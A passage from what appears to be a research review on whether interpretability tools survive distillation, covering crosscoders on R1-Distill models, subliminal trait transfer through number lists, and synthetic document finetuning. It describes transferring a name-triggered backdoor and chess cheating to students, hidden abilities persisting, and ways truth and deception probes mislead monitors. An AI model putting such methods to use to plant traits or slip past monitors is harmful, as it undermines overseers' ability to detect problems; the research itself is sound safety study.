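where $v$ is the score when only the named words are visible. Distilled models had fewer strong interactions than either kind of control, so size alone cannot explain this change.

One of the six distillation methods trained the student on text written by the teacher. It raised the overlap between the strongest tenth of the student's and teacher's interactions from 20% to 27% in a small GPT-2, but only from 21.4% to 21.6% in LLaMA-7B. The baseline is the model without further training, so ordinary finetuning might account for some of the rise. The overlap also measures only how the output depends on the input, not how the model arranges its activations.

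A student may also lack rare features because its teacher lacks them. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) found that classifiers trained without a teacher learned many features that occur in only a few examples. Teachers had fewer such features, and their students had similarly few. Even a student with enough capacity may not learn everything in its teacher. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distilled a single toy MLP layer into another of the same design and width, and the student did not learn all of the teacher's neurons.

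### Running the teacher's SAE on the student

Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested whether interpretability tools transfer from teacher to student by running SAEs fitted to GPT-2 on DistilGPT2, giving both models the same stories. With layers paired by number, the SAE for layer 5 had a reconstruction error 35 times as high on the student as on the teacher. The average correlation between a latent's activity in the two models was only 0.09.

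Much of this came from comparing the wrong layers, since layer 5 is the last layer of DistilGPT2 but a middle layer of GPT-2. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka matched layers by relative depth, the correlation rose to about 0.53 in the middle and late layers, but it was still almost zero in an early pair. Even in the better-matched layers, latents were only about half as active in the student as in the teacher. A monitor with a fixed threshold would miss many cases, even if its latents still had the right meaning. The researchers did not refit the SAEs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss was due to staleness.

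They also examined two known GPT-2 circuits. DistilGPT2 got only 35% of the indirect-object examples right, compared with 95% for GPT-2. Its score was below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, and no student head replaced the teacher's heads that attend to the correct name. In the other task, the model had to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. DistilGPT2 gave later years 88% as much probability as GPT-2 did. Its head 1 in layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as GPT-2's head 1 in layer 9 (correlation 0.945).

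Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student actively moving the mechanism to an earlier layer. But Haskins and Adams found that the same pair of heads computes the next number, so the student may have inherited it. Either way, an auditor who knew where to look could carry over a tool for the year comparison, but a tool for the indirect-object circuit would have nothing equivalent to monitor.

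### Students trained on generated reasoning

DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models using the other kind of distillation, finetuning existing Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by R1, its much larger reasoning model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes many replications, which typically use mathematics or coding problems with validated solutions from R1. Because finetuning does not change a model's size, researchers can compare a student with the model it started from and rule out capacity as a cause of any differences.

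Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, made this comparison with Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used a crosscoder, an SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. Let $a^A$ and $a^B$ be the activations of the base model and the distilled model on the same token. A joint encoder produces one list of latents, from which separate decoders reconstruct each model's activation:

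$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^A a^A + W_{\text{enc}}^B a^B + b\right), \qquad \hat a^A = W_{\text{dec}}^A z + b^A, \qquad \hat a^B = W_{\text{dec}}^B z + b^B$$

Each latent $k$ therefore has one strength $z_k$ but two directions, $d_k^A$ and $d_k^B$. Training minimises the reconstruction error in both models plus a sparsity penalty, $\sum_k z_k(\|d_k^A\|+\|d_k^B\|)$. To see which model uses a latent, Baek and Tegmark calculate the distilled model's share of the combined length:

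$$r_k = \frac{\|d_k^B\|}{\|d_k^A\|+\|d_k^B\|}$$

A latent with equal lengths in the two models has a share of 0.5. If its length is 1 in the base model and 3 in the distilled one, the share is 0.75. A share of 1 means the latent belongs only to the distilled model.

Each crosscoder had 32,768 latents and was trained on activations from halfway through the models, using 200 million tokens of R1's reasoning and 200 million of general text. Most latents were shared about equally between the two models being compared, and the number fell exponentially as latents became more specific to one model. Those most specific to the distilled models included one for self-reflection, which was active where the model was about to reconsider its solution with "Wait", and one for checking a result.

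When Baek and Tegmark switched off groups of latents tied to words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "However", the distilled model became less likely to produce those words, while the base model hardly changed. Some of this difference comes from the test itself, because they chose latents with a share above 0.5, and removing such a latent subtracts a smaller vector from the base model than from the distilled one.

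Steering provides more convincing evidence. Adding the direction of a single reasoning latent made the distilled model check its answer repeatedly, even for "What is 5-1?". Another direction, which the researchers associate with drawing conclusions, had the opposite effect. When asked to continue 16, 32, 48, the model steered this way added 16 and answered 64, while the unsteered model first tried multiplication and other patterns. Manipulating the self-reflection latents did not make the base model correct itself more often.

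The 14-billion-parameter crosscoder had a higher average share than the smaller ones, which suggests that larger students develop more features of their own. Baek and Tegmark also tested how well the activations formed analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". The distilled model generally did worse than its base model at 1.5 billion parameters, but better in every category at 14 billion. These trends are tentative because they rest on only three model sizes.

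### When a feature only looks new

Crosscoders trained with this kind of penalty can also misclassify a shared feature as unique to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. If a feature is weaker in one model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero. The crosscoder can also split a shared feature into two latents, one for each model, without increasing the penalty. For example, the penalty is 2 for one latent with strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model, and it is also 2 for two latents with strength 1 that each have a direction of length 1 in only one model.

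Minder and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents that appeared to belong only to the chat model had one of these problems. A BatchTopK crosscoder, one of the three designs in Gupte and colleagues' experiment, largely avoided both. Baek and Tegmark used the older penalty, so some of their apparently new features may already have existed in the base model.

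*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The researchers used an R1-Distill model and its base, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the base model on reasoning written by the distilled model and averaged the base model's activations shortly before each point of backtracking. They then subtracted its overall average activation to get a direction they could use as a steering vector.

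This vector caused backtracking in the distilled model about as well as one computed from the distilled model itself. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and neither caused backtracking in the base model. A steering vector computed before training on generated text therefore still worked afterwards, but a test on the base model alone would have missed its effect on backtracking.

The vector was a poor probe, though, because the direction was present throughout the reasoning and did not reliably mark where the model backtracked. A tool that works well for changing a behaviour can therefore be bad for detecting it. Ward and colleagues think the direction may be one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

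*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) seems to conflict with that finding, since it attributes the most important weights in the same distilled Llama mainly to finetuning on R1's text. Both findings could be true, because many of those weights were in the final layer, while Ward and colleagues' vector worked best around layer 10 of 32. Later layers may have learned to use an existing direction in a new way.

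### What comes before "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for features that make the distilled Llama model more or less likely to write "wait". They trained a crosscoder on the distilled model and its base, then estimated how much each of its 32,768 latents contributed to the probability of "wait" at the preceding token. They studied the 50 latents that raised that probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

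Latents that lowered the probability of "wait" had more varied effects than those that raised it. Steering with them made the model return to an earlier step, express uncertainty, recall unrelated facts or finish its answer, whereas several of the latents that raised the probability just made the model repeat "wait" when strengthened. More of the latents that lowered the probability appeared specific to the distilled model, so training on R1's reasoning may also have taught the model when not to reconsider. Classifying latents as specific to the distilled model has the same weakness here as in Baek and Tegmark's work, as Troitskii and colleagues acknowledge.

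They judged these changes in style from a single prompt, but they also tested four latents on 100 mathematics problems. Steering made the answers 21–45% longer but did not substantially improve accuracy, which stayed close to the original 81% for three latents and fell to 61% for the fourth, the one that had raised the probability of "wait".

A "self-reflection" latent might detect the word "wait" rather than the reasoning around it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected SAE latents that were much more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of the words associated with them into non-reasoning passages. This activated 45–90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them, or paraphrased reasoning so that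 it no longer did. No latent passed all the tests for representing reasoning itself.

A sparsity penalty can favour such verbal cues. Suppose "wait" adds 5 along one direction, and the reasoning adds 0.5 along each of 100 others, for the same combined length of 5. If the penalty subtracts 1 from every latent and sets negative results to zero, the cue remains at 4 and the reasoning falls to zero. Generated reasoning may be especially prone to this because it repeats one teacher's habits throughout. Ward and colleagues' vector is a partial exception, since it did not directly raise the score of "wait" or "but".

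### Better answers without the teacher's mechanism

None of these studies of R1-Distill models examined R1's internals, so they don't show whether the students reason the way their teacher does. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) compared students with their teacher on a simpler task. A model read a description of which object is in which box, then had to name the contents of one box. The teacher was a finetuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the student had 1 billion.

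Earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible for this task. Wadhwa and colleagues matched student heads to teacher heads by how much accuracy fell when they switched each one off. They then trained one student only on the teacher's answers. They trained another on those answers and also to make its matched heads more similar to the teacher's, as measured by CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs.

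Training on answers alone made the student better at the task without making it much more like its teacher internally. Accuracy rose from 68% to 73–75%, depending on which parameters the researchers trained, but the similarity of the matched heads rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. With the extra objective, accuracy reached 77% and similarity 0.71. The researchers also ranked each model's heads by their causal effect on the answer. The correlation between the two models' rankings was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers alone and 0.55 with the extra objective.

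Imitation may still be able to reproduce a mechanism, since the tasks were narrow and much more varied output from the teacher might constrain the student more tightly. Some of the original matches may also have been wrong, because two heads can cause the same loss of accuracy while serving different functions. However, matching heads at random made accuracy worse, which suggests that the original matches captured something useful. A probe for an object's location could be accurate on the teacher and inaccurate on the student, even when both models name the right object.

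### Abilities the teacher does not show

A teacher may also have abilities it never displays, for example because developers trained it not to use them. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether distillation passes such abilities to a student. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and an otherwise identical model on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

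Both students learned to behave almost exactly like the English-only model. But the student that started from the bilingual weights recovered Korean after a little finetuning on it, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. An experiment on addition and multiplication gave the same result. Two students with nearly identical outputs can therefore have very different hidden abilities.

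Lee and colleagues then used more realistic teachers, which had learned Korean and been trained to suppress it. Distilling these teachers into randomly initialised students again made Korean much harder to recover, in some cases nearly as hard as if the student had never seen it. It helped less when the suppression method had also damaged abilities worth keeping. They also tried starting points between the two extremes by mixing random noise into the suppressed model's weights:

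$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is the noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original model the noise replaces. Higher values of $\alpha$ removed the hidden ability more thoroughly but required more training to restore the useful abilities.

These students learned from probabilities on existing text, and Lee and colleagues measured how fast the students relearned an ability but did not probe their activations. A student trained on text from a teacher that never writes Korean would receive even less information about Korean. Traits can also pass to a student through outputs that seem unrelated to them. This is called subliminal learning, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports it even between models with different pretraining data.

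For an auditor, a student's starting weights may therefore matter as much as its teacher. R1-Distill models start from pretrained Qwen and Llama models, so they may keep hidden abilities that R1 does not have, and an auditor who studied only R1 would miss these. A randomly initialised student might lack an ability that its teacher had suppressed, in which case a probe for that ability would be correct to find nothing.

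### Carrying a tool over

A tool fitted to R1 cannot run on one of its smaller students without changes, because their activation vectors have different lengths. A team can more easily reuse a tool fitted to the model the student started from, as Ward and colleagues did. If the student has fewer layers, the team should start at a similar relative depth and then check nearby layers. Probes could read every number in the sequence perfectly from layer 4 in DistilGPT2 and from layer 6 in GPT-2.

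Training a new SAE is often more practical. The research group EleutherAI trained one on the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill Qwen model, and *Resa* (2025) uses that SAE to train other reasoning models. Researchers must label the new latents, though, and could easily overstate what a latent represents when it responds to phrases the teacher uses often.

The clearest missing experiment is to finetune two copies of one model on the same problems, one with solutions written by people and the other with solutions written by a teacher model, matched for length and correctness. Researchers could then test the same probes, SAEs and steering vectors on both copies, before and after refitting these tools. They could also train a third copy to match the teacher's probabilities on the human solutions, which would separate the effect of imitating the teacher from the effect of training on text it generated.

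Researchers could also train a crosscoder directly on R1 and one of its students. This could show which of the teacher's features appear in the student, provided they also include the student's starting model to identify features it already had. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) has already compared models as different as GPT-OSS-20B and a distilled Qwen3-8B. For safety monitors, researchers would also need labelled examples of deception and harmful intent, since the existing comparisons mostly concern numbers, names and ways of reasoning.

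## Trait-transfer experiments: internal changes carried by seemingly neutral generated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through seemingly unrelated outputs. They used a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it continue short lists of numbers. After training only on these lists, a student model named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

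The student never saw the system prompt, and a filter discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers in the requested format. In a replication reported in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a typical remaining reply begins "654, 823, 571". Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the numbers or when the student came from a different base model than the teacher.

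### Measuring the change as a direction

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student mainly learns a steering vector. They used the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, and gave each teacher a system prompt such as "You love cats". After the format filter, another model removed lists that might hint at the trait, such as by including the number 9 for a cat's nine lives. Each student then trained on 10,000 examples, usually for two passes.

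They trained the students with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. Blank and colleagues used a correction of rank 8, which can change a matrix's output along at most eight directions. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, a correction of this rank has 64,000 weights, compared with 16 million in the matrix itself. Training raised the share of Qwen's answers that named the cat from 2% to 68%, averaged over six runs.

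Blank and colleagues then computed two vectors from activations at the marker that opens the model's reply. Let $x$ be a request for numbers, $s_{\text{trait}}$ the system prompt about cats and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ a neutral one:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{trait}},x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\right]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\right]$$

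The teacher vector is the average effect of the system prompt on an unchanged model. The student vector is the average effect of training, measured with the same neutral prompt before and after. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors, averaged over all layers, during the first 1,000 training steps. The similarity rose steadily for every trait, but stayed near 0.1 for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt.

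All these vectors come from requests for numbers, so vectors for different traits partly overlap. When Blank and colleagues subtracted the average over all traits, each student's vector still closely matched its own teacher's and typically had almost no similarity to the other teachers' vectors. So the training data had moved the activations in a direction specific to the trait.

### Removing and adding the direction

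Blank and colleagues intervened on both models to test whether these directions cause the transfer. When they removed the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, with the system prompt still in place, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector without the system prompt, students acquired the preference. In several LoRA configurations, these students named the cat about 20 times as often as the original model did.

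Adding the student vector to the original model produced much of the preference without any training. In the trained student, resetting the activations along that vector to the original model's values removed more than half of the preference. The vector therefore accounts for most of the trait, but not all of it. Adding the teacher vector also made the original model better at predicting the teacher's numbers, but the improvement was only 32% as large as with the system prompt.

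The strength of the vector also helps predict which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of 0.752 between how often Qwen named the animal when steered with the teacher vector and how often a trained student named it. Steering never made Qwen prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and those preferences did not transfer. Steering worked well for the peacock, but the preference transferred only after ten passes over the data instead of two.

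Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, which don't correspond to any recognisable trait. Training students on the numbers these teachers generated still shifted the students' activations along the random vectors. Generated text can therefore change a model's internals in a consistent way that behavioural tests would probably miss.

### Optimizer, rank and amount of data

In Blank and colleagues' experiments, transfer depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each change by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Students trained with Adam acquired the preference, but students trained with SGD did not, even when they fitted the numbers equally well. The gradients had only a small component along the teacher vector, and it had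 little effect under SGD because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates.

Full finetuning, which updates all the weights, did not transfer the preference either. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) got the same result in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They also found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, and concluded that the effect depends on LoRA. In their experiments, though, SGD did produce transfer.

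Feng and colleagues showed that the transfer requires neither LoRA nor Adam. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every LoRA rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully finetuned student did so 3% of the time. But with 500,000 lists, students at every rank tested acquired the preference strongly, as did fully finetuned students. Training with SGD instead of Adam transferred the preference with 100,000 different lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated 30 times for the same number of steps.

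Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints on training favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to fit many lists than memorising each one. One result supports this: a rank-256 student that otherwise barely learned a preference acquired it when large weight changes were penalised. Developers can't count on full training to prevent such transfer, since pretraining updates all the weights and uses far more data than these experiments. They reported each result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures are closer to the maximum possible transfer than to the typical amount.

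### Where the signal sits in the numbers

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, attribute the transfer to entangled tokens. A model scores each possible next token $i$ by taking the dot product of its final activation $h$ and the token's output vector $u_i$, so $f_i = u_i \cdot h$. Some output vectors must overlap because there are many more tokens than dimensions. Suppose the vectors for "owl" and "087" have length 1 and an overlap of 0.1. If the system prompt moves the activation by 5 along the "owl" vector, the score of "087" rises by 0.5, which multiplies its odds by about 1.65. A student that learns to write "087" more often would also become more likely to write "owl".

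This account explains why numbers can affect a model's animal preference without any training. When Zur and colleagues told Qwen in its system prompt that it loved the number 23, the share of answers preferring cats rose from 1% to 90%. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in lists from the teacher that preferred that animal than in other teachers' lists. When the researchers stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from choosing tokens with a probability below 5%, the success rate of transfer fell from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens seem to contribute to transfer but can't fully explain it.

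Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues proposed a different explanation based on divergence tokens, summarised in *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026). At most points in a list, teachers with different favourite animals would write the same next number. At a few points, several numbers are about equally likely, and the system prompt determines which one the teacher writes. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded these positions from training, most of the transfer disappeared. Transfer persisted when they excluded entangled tokens, which is strong evidence that transfer does not require entanglement.

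Entanglement also fits poorly with how specific the preference is. If training only made "cat" more likely, a student should also name the cat when asked for its least favourite animal, but Blank and colleagues note that it doesn't. Divergence tokens are easier to reconcile with a steering vector. A vector added to the teacher's activations could change which number it picks when several are almost equally likely, and the student could learn the vector from those choices. Schrodi and colleagues' account would then explain which parts of the text the student learns the preference from, and Blank and colleagues' account would explain how the model changes as a result.

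### Why the starting weights matter

Neither the tokens nor the vector alone explains why teacher and student usually need the same starting weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this, and a simplified version shows the idea. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared start by a small change $\Delta_T$. For any input, its output then changes by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If a student at the same starting point takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference between the outputs, its weights change by

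$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its $J$ is then different from the teacher's.

Cloud and colleagues illustrated this with small image classifiers that have ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher did and trains only on random noise, learning to match only the teacher's spare outputs. It can then classify digits with roughly 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

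The theorem covers a single small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed 100 students through full training. On 78% of steps, the update that trained the student to match the spare outputs also pointed slightly towards better digit classification. The average cosine similarity was 0.0075. Removing this component at each step reduced final accuracy from 55% to 10% but did not visibly affect how well the student matched the spare outputs.

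Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, describe the starting weights shared by teacher and student as a common coordinate system. When they trained the teacher at a high learning rate, its weights moved far from the start. The teacher still classified 95% of digits correctly, and its spare outputs contained nearly as much information about the digits as before, but its student performed at chance. In another experiment, freezing the student's first layer reduced its accuracy from 42% to 15%, while freezing the last layer reduced it only to 38%. The student seems to learn hidden activations that the output weights, inherited from the shared start, can already decode.

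Chauhan and Shah used CKA to measure the similarity between the teacher's and student's hidden activations. When they varied the distance between starting weights, CKA correlated with student accuracy at 0.98. But when they varied the teacher's learning rate, the student's accuracy fell to chance while CKA fell only from 0.96 to 0.89. A high CKA score therefore does not guarantee that one network can use another's representation.

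These results apply most directly to small classifiers. Blank and colleagues tried to reproduce the transfer in such classifiers by training only the biases, which add constant vectors to the activations, but accuracy stayed near chance. Shared starting weights may thus matter in both classifiers and language models, but a single vector explains the change only in language models.

### Why a vector does not carry over to another family

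Blank and colleagues also tested whether steering a model with its own vector for a trait helps it predict text from another model with the same trait. They computed vectors for ten traits in both Qwen and OLMo-3-7B. Steering a model with its own vector reliably made it better at predicting number lists it had written under the matching system prompt. But steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

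The reason is probably that a direction for cats both makes the model write about cats, which is similar in any model, and changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens, which depends on accidents of that model's weights. Suppose the cat direction makes 23 more likely in Qwen and 871 more likely in OLMo. A list from a cat-loving Qwen would then contain too many 23s, rather than the extra 871s that steering OLMo towards cats would produce. After the filter removes anything related to cats, only these accidental effects remain.

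Actual training gave the same result. OLMo students trained on Qwen's numbers did not acquire Qwen's preference, and neither did Qwen students trained on OLMo's. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, students that differed in size from their teacher gained at most 0.7 percentage points, while a student of the same size gained 66. OLMo's Instruct and Think versions are more closely related, and each version's vectors could predict the other's text.

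The rule that transfer requires a shared base model has exceptions. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. A teacher's answers to ordinary instructions can also carry a preference across models, even after filtering. Later analyses traced this to faint references to the preference, which careful readers could often find. Transfer through such references would not depend on shared weights.

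### A disagreement about prompted teachers

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, most directly challenge the steering-vector account. Using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they compared teachers biased by a system prompt with teachers biased by a steering vector. Students of the steered teachers shifted their activations along the teacher's vector, most strongly at the layer where the researchers added it. Students of the prompted teachers showed almost no such shift, though they learned the preference about as well or better.

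Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers computed the vectors. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues measured how the system prompt changed the model's activations on requests for numbers. That change could lie in a direction that Hadley and Gultepe's method doesn't capture. But Hadley and Gultepe also froze the model and trained a single vector on the prompted teacher's numbers, and this did not reliably transfer the preference. Morgulis and Hewitt recovered the vector from a steered teacher's data but, similarly, not from a prompted teacher's. A vector may therefore summarise much of what a LoRA student has learned, yet be hard to learn directly from the same data.

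Hadley and Gultepe agree that accidental structure in the weights matters. They added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights before the experiment. If meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, it grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They tried only one version of this test.

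### What the change means for interpretability tools

Inspecting the training text would not reveal these changes, and running it through the original model might not either. Hadley and Gultepe compared Gemma's activations on a steered teacher's numbers with those on ordinary numbers and found no sign of the animal. Comparing the trained student with its starting model on the same prompts can reveal the change as a direction, as it did for Blank and colleagues. But when the teacher had been prompted, the words Hadley and Gultepe decoded from this direction were mostly unrelated to the animal.

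Even a recognisable direction in a student's activations may identify the concept its teacher favoured or disliked without showing which attitude the teacher held. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students of Qwen3-VL, a model that also processes images, on number lists alone. In 53 of 56 students, the activations for unrelated images moved towards those for images of the teacher's favoured concept. For owls and for the colour crimson, the shift was about the same whether the teacher loved or hated the concept. A constant vector accounted for much of the change. When the teacher loved a colour, the student's activations also shifted, but using those activations to guide an image generator barely changed the colours it produced.

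A transferred trait can also depend on the system prompt. One of Nief and colleagues' student models was trained, with Qwen's default system prompt in place, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with that prompt and 13% with no system prompt. Most of the effect in the students they examined came from changes at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, so an auditor who left the prompt out could miss the change.

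None of these experiments tested an existing probe or SAE on the student, but a constant shift in activations would change all of a linear probe's scores by the same amount. In the earlier toy model, the deception probe has weights (1, 0) and an offset of −1. If training adds (1.2, 0) to every activation, the score for a neutral statement rises from −1 to 0.2, and the probe wrongly flags it as deceptive. Changing the offset to −2.2 restores the old scores. But if the shift means the model has become more inclined to deceive, this correction would hide the change an auditor wants to find.

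### More complex traits and ordinary training data

Most of these traits are simple preferences that a system prompt can also produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complex ones. They finetuned a teacher to count letters accurately, then trained a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60% in the best setup. A steering vector trained directly on the counting task and added at one layer captured less than the student had learned. It reached 49% accuracy and got no counts above ten right, while the student got 11% of those right.

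Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its number lists did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with male names or no names. Comparing average activations on ordinary prompts might miss a change like this. In another experiment, number lists from a teacher steered to cheat at chess raised the student's cheating rate from 11% to 58%. In both experiments, the students trained by matching the teacher's probabilities for each token. The backdoor also transferred when students trained on the text alone, but more weakly and with 50 times as much data.

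Researchers deliberately gave the teachers all these traits. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that biases that arise naturally in training may transfer differently. The students also learned from one teacher at a time, whereas a pretraining corpus combines human text with the output of several generators. The generators' accidental patterns might dilute or cancel one another.

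The stage of training may matter as much as the data mixture. A model pretrained from random weights normally doesn't start from the same weights as the model that wrote its data, so the theorem gives no reason to expect transfer, although one study mentioned earlier reports it between models with different pretraining data. These experiments are much closer to the case where a developer further trains a model on text from a finetuned copy of the same model. Blank and colleagues found that traits can also transfer through rewritten text. A teacher that preferred tigers paraphrased ordinary instruction data without changing its meaning, and a Llama student trained on the filtered paraphrases acquired the preference.

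## Belief-implanting experiments: how synthetic documents move truth probes

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on generated documents that all presuppose a claim researchers want the model to believe. In the subliminal-learning experiments, by contrast, the training text never mentioned the trait it passed on. The internal change is easier to study in SDF because researchers know which statement to test. They can test that statement with a truth probe, a linear probe fitted to separate true statements from false ones.

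### How synthetic document finetuning works

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), although the usual temperature is about 350°F.

The researchers start from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake example, bakers also use frozen butter and add vinegar and boiling water to the batter. A language model then lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It proposes specific documents of each type, writes them in full, then criticises and revises each draft. Revisions that made the drafts agree with the description and state the claim more directly strengthened the resulting belief a lot. Making the drafts look more realistic mattered much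 less.

Slocum and colleagues finetune the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They use LoRA, the low-rank method from the subliminal-learning experiments. Every synthetic document starts with the same short tag, and the model is trained to predict each next token except those in the tag. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brings up the implanted topic in answers to barely related questions. With the tag, it can learn to bring up a topic such as cakes when the tag appears instead of everywhere. SDF still tends to leave traces in activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents or more ordinary text reduces these traces.

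Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model had absorbed a claim by giving it tasks that depended on the claim without stating it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also had another model argue against the claim over several turns. Most SDF beliefs passed both kinds of test, though claims that contradict basic knowledge did worse. A model that only had the claim in its system prompt also used it in tasks, but often gave it up when challenged.

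### What a standard truth probe reads

The researchers fitted a truth probe to activations at layer 35 of the finetuned model, using 200 true and false items built from an encyclopedic database. Each item describes something, such as a Colombian airline, gives two possible categories for it, and ends with the right or wrong one. The probe reads the activation at the last token. None of the items concerns the implanted claim, so the probe is fitted only on ordinary facts before it is applied to that claim.

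Slocum and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question about the claim into a pair of statements, one ending with the implanted answer (450°F) and the other with the original answer (350°F). They counted a pair as inverted only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original as false. A probe that guessed at random would invert about a quarter of the pairs, and one that classified everything as true would invert none. A rate near 100% therefore can't come from a probe that has merely stopped working.

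SDF inverted the probe's reading at a high rate for most claims. The exceptions were the claims the researchers classed as most egregious, including the cake claim and an inverse-cube law of gravity. When the statements were presented as ordinary chat answers, inversion after SDF was more moderate, and the probe also made errors on the original model, which had no implanted belief. That seems to be because the probe was fitted only on multiple-choice text, not because of the synthetic documents.

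The experiment shows that even a probe fitted to the finetuned model can classify a falsehood as true. It doesn't test a probe fitted before finetuning.

### When an inverted reading is correct

Whether this is a failure depends on what the probe is for. Suppose a monitor flags any answer that the probe classifies as false. If a model that has come to believe the cake claim tells a user to bake at 450°F, the monitor does not flag the answer. That is correct for a lie detector, since the model is mistaken, not lying. If an operator then instructs the model to say 350°F, the monitor flags the correct answer, which is also right for a lie detector because the model believes the answer is false. A team using the monitor to catch factual errors would get the wrong result in both cases.

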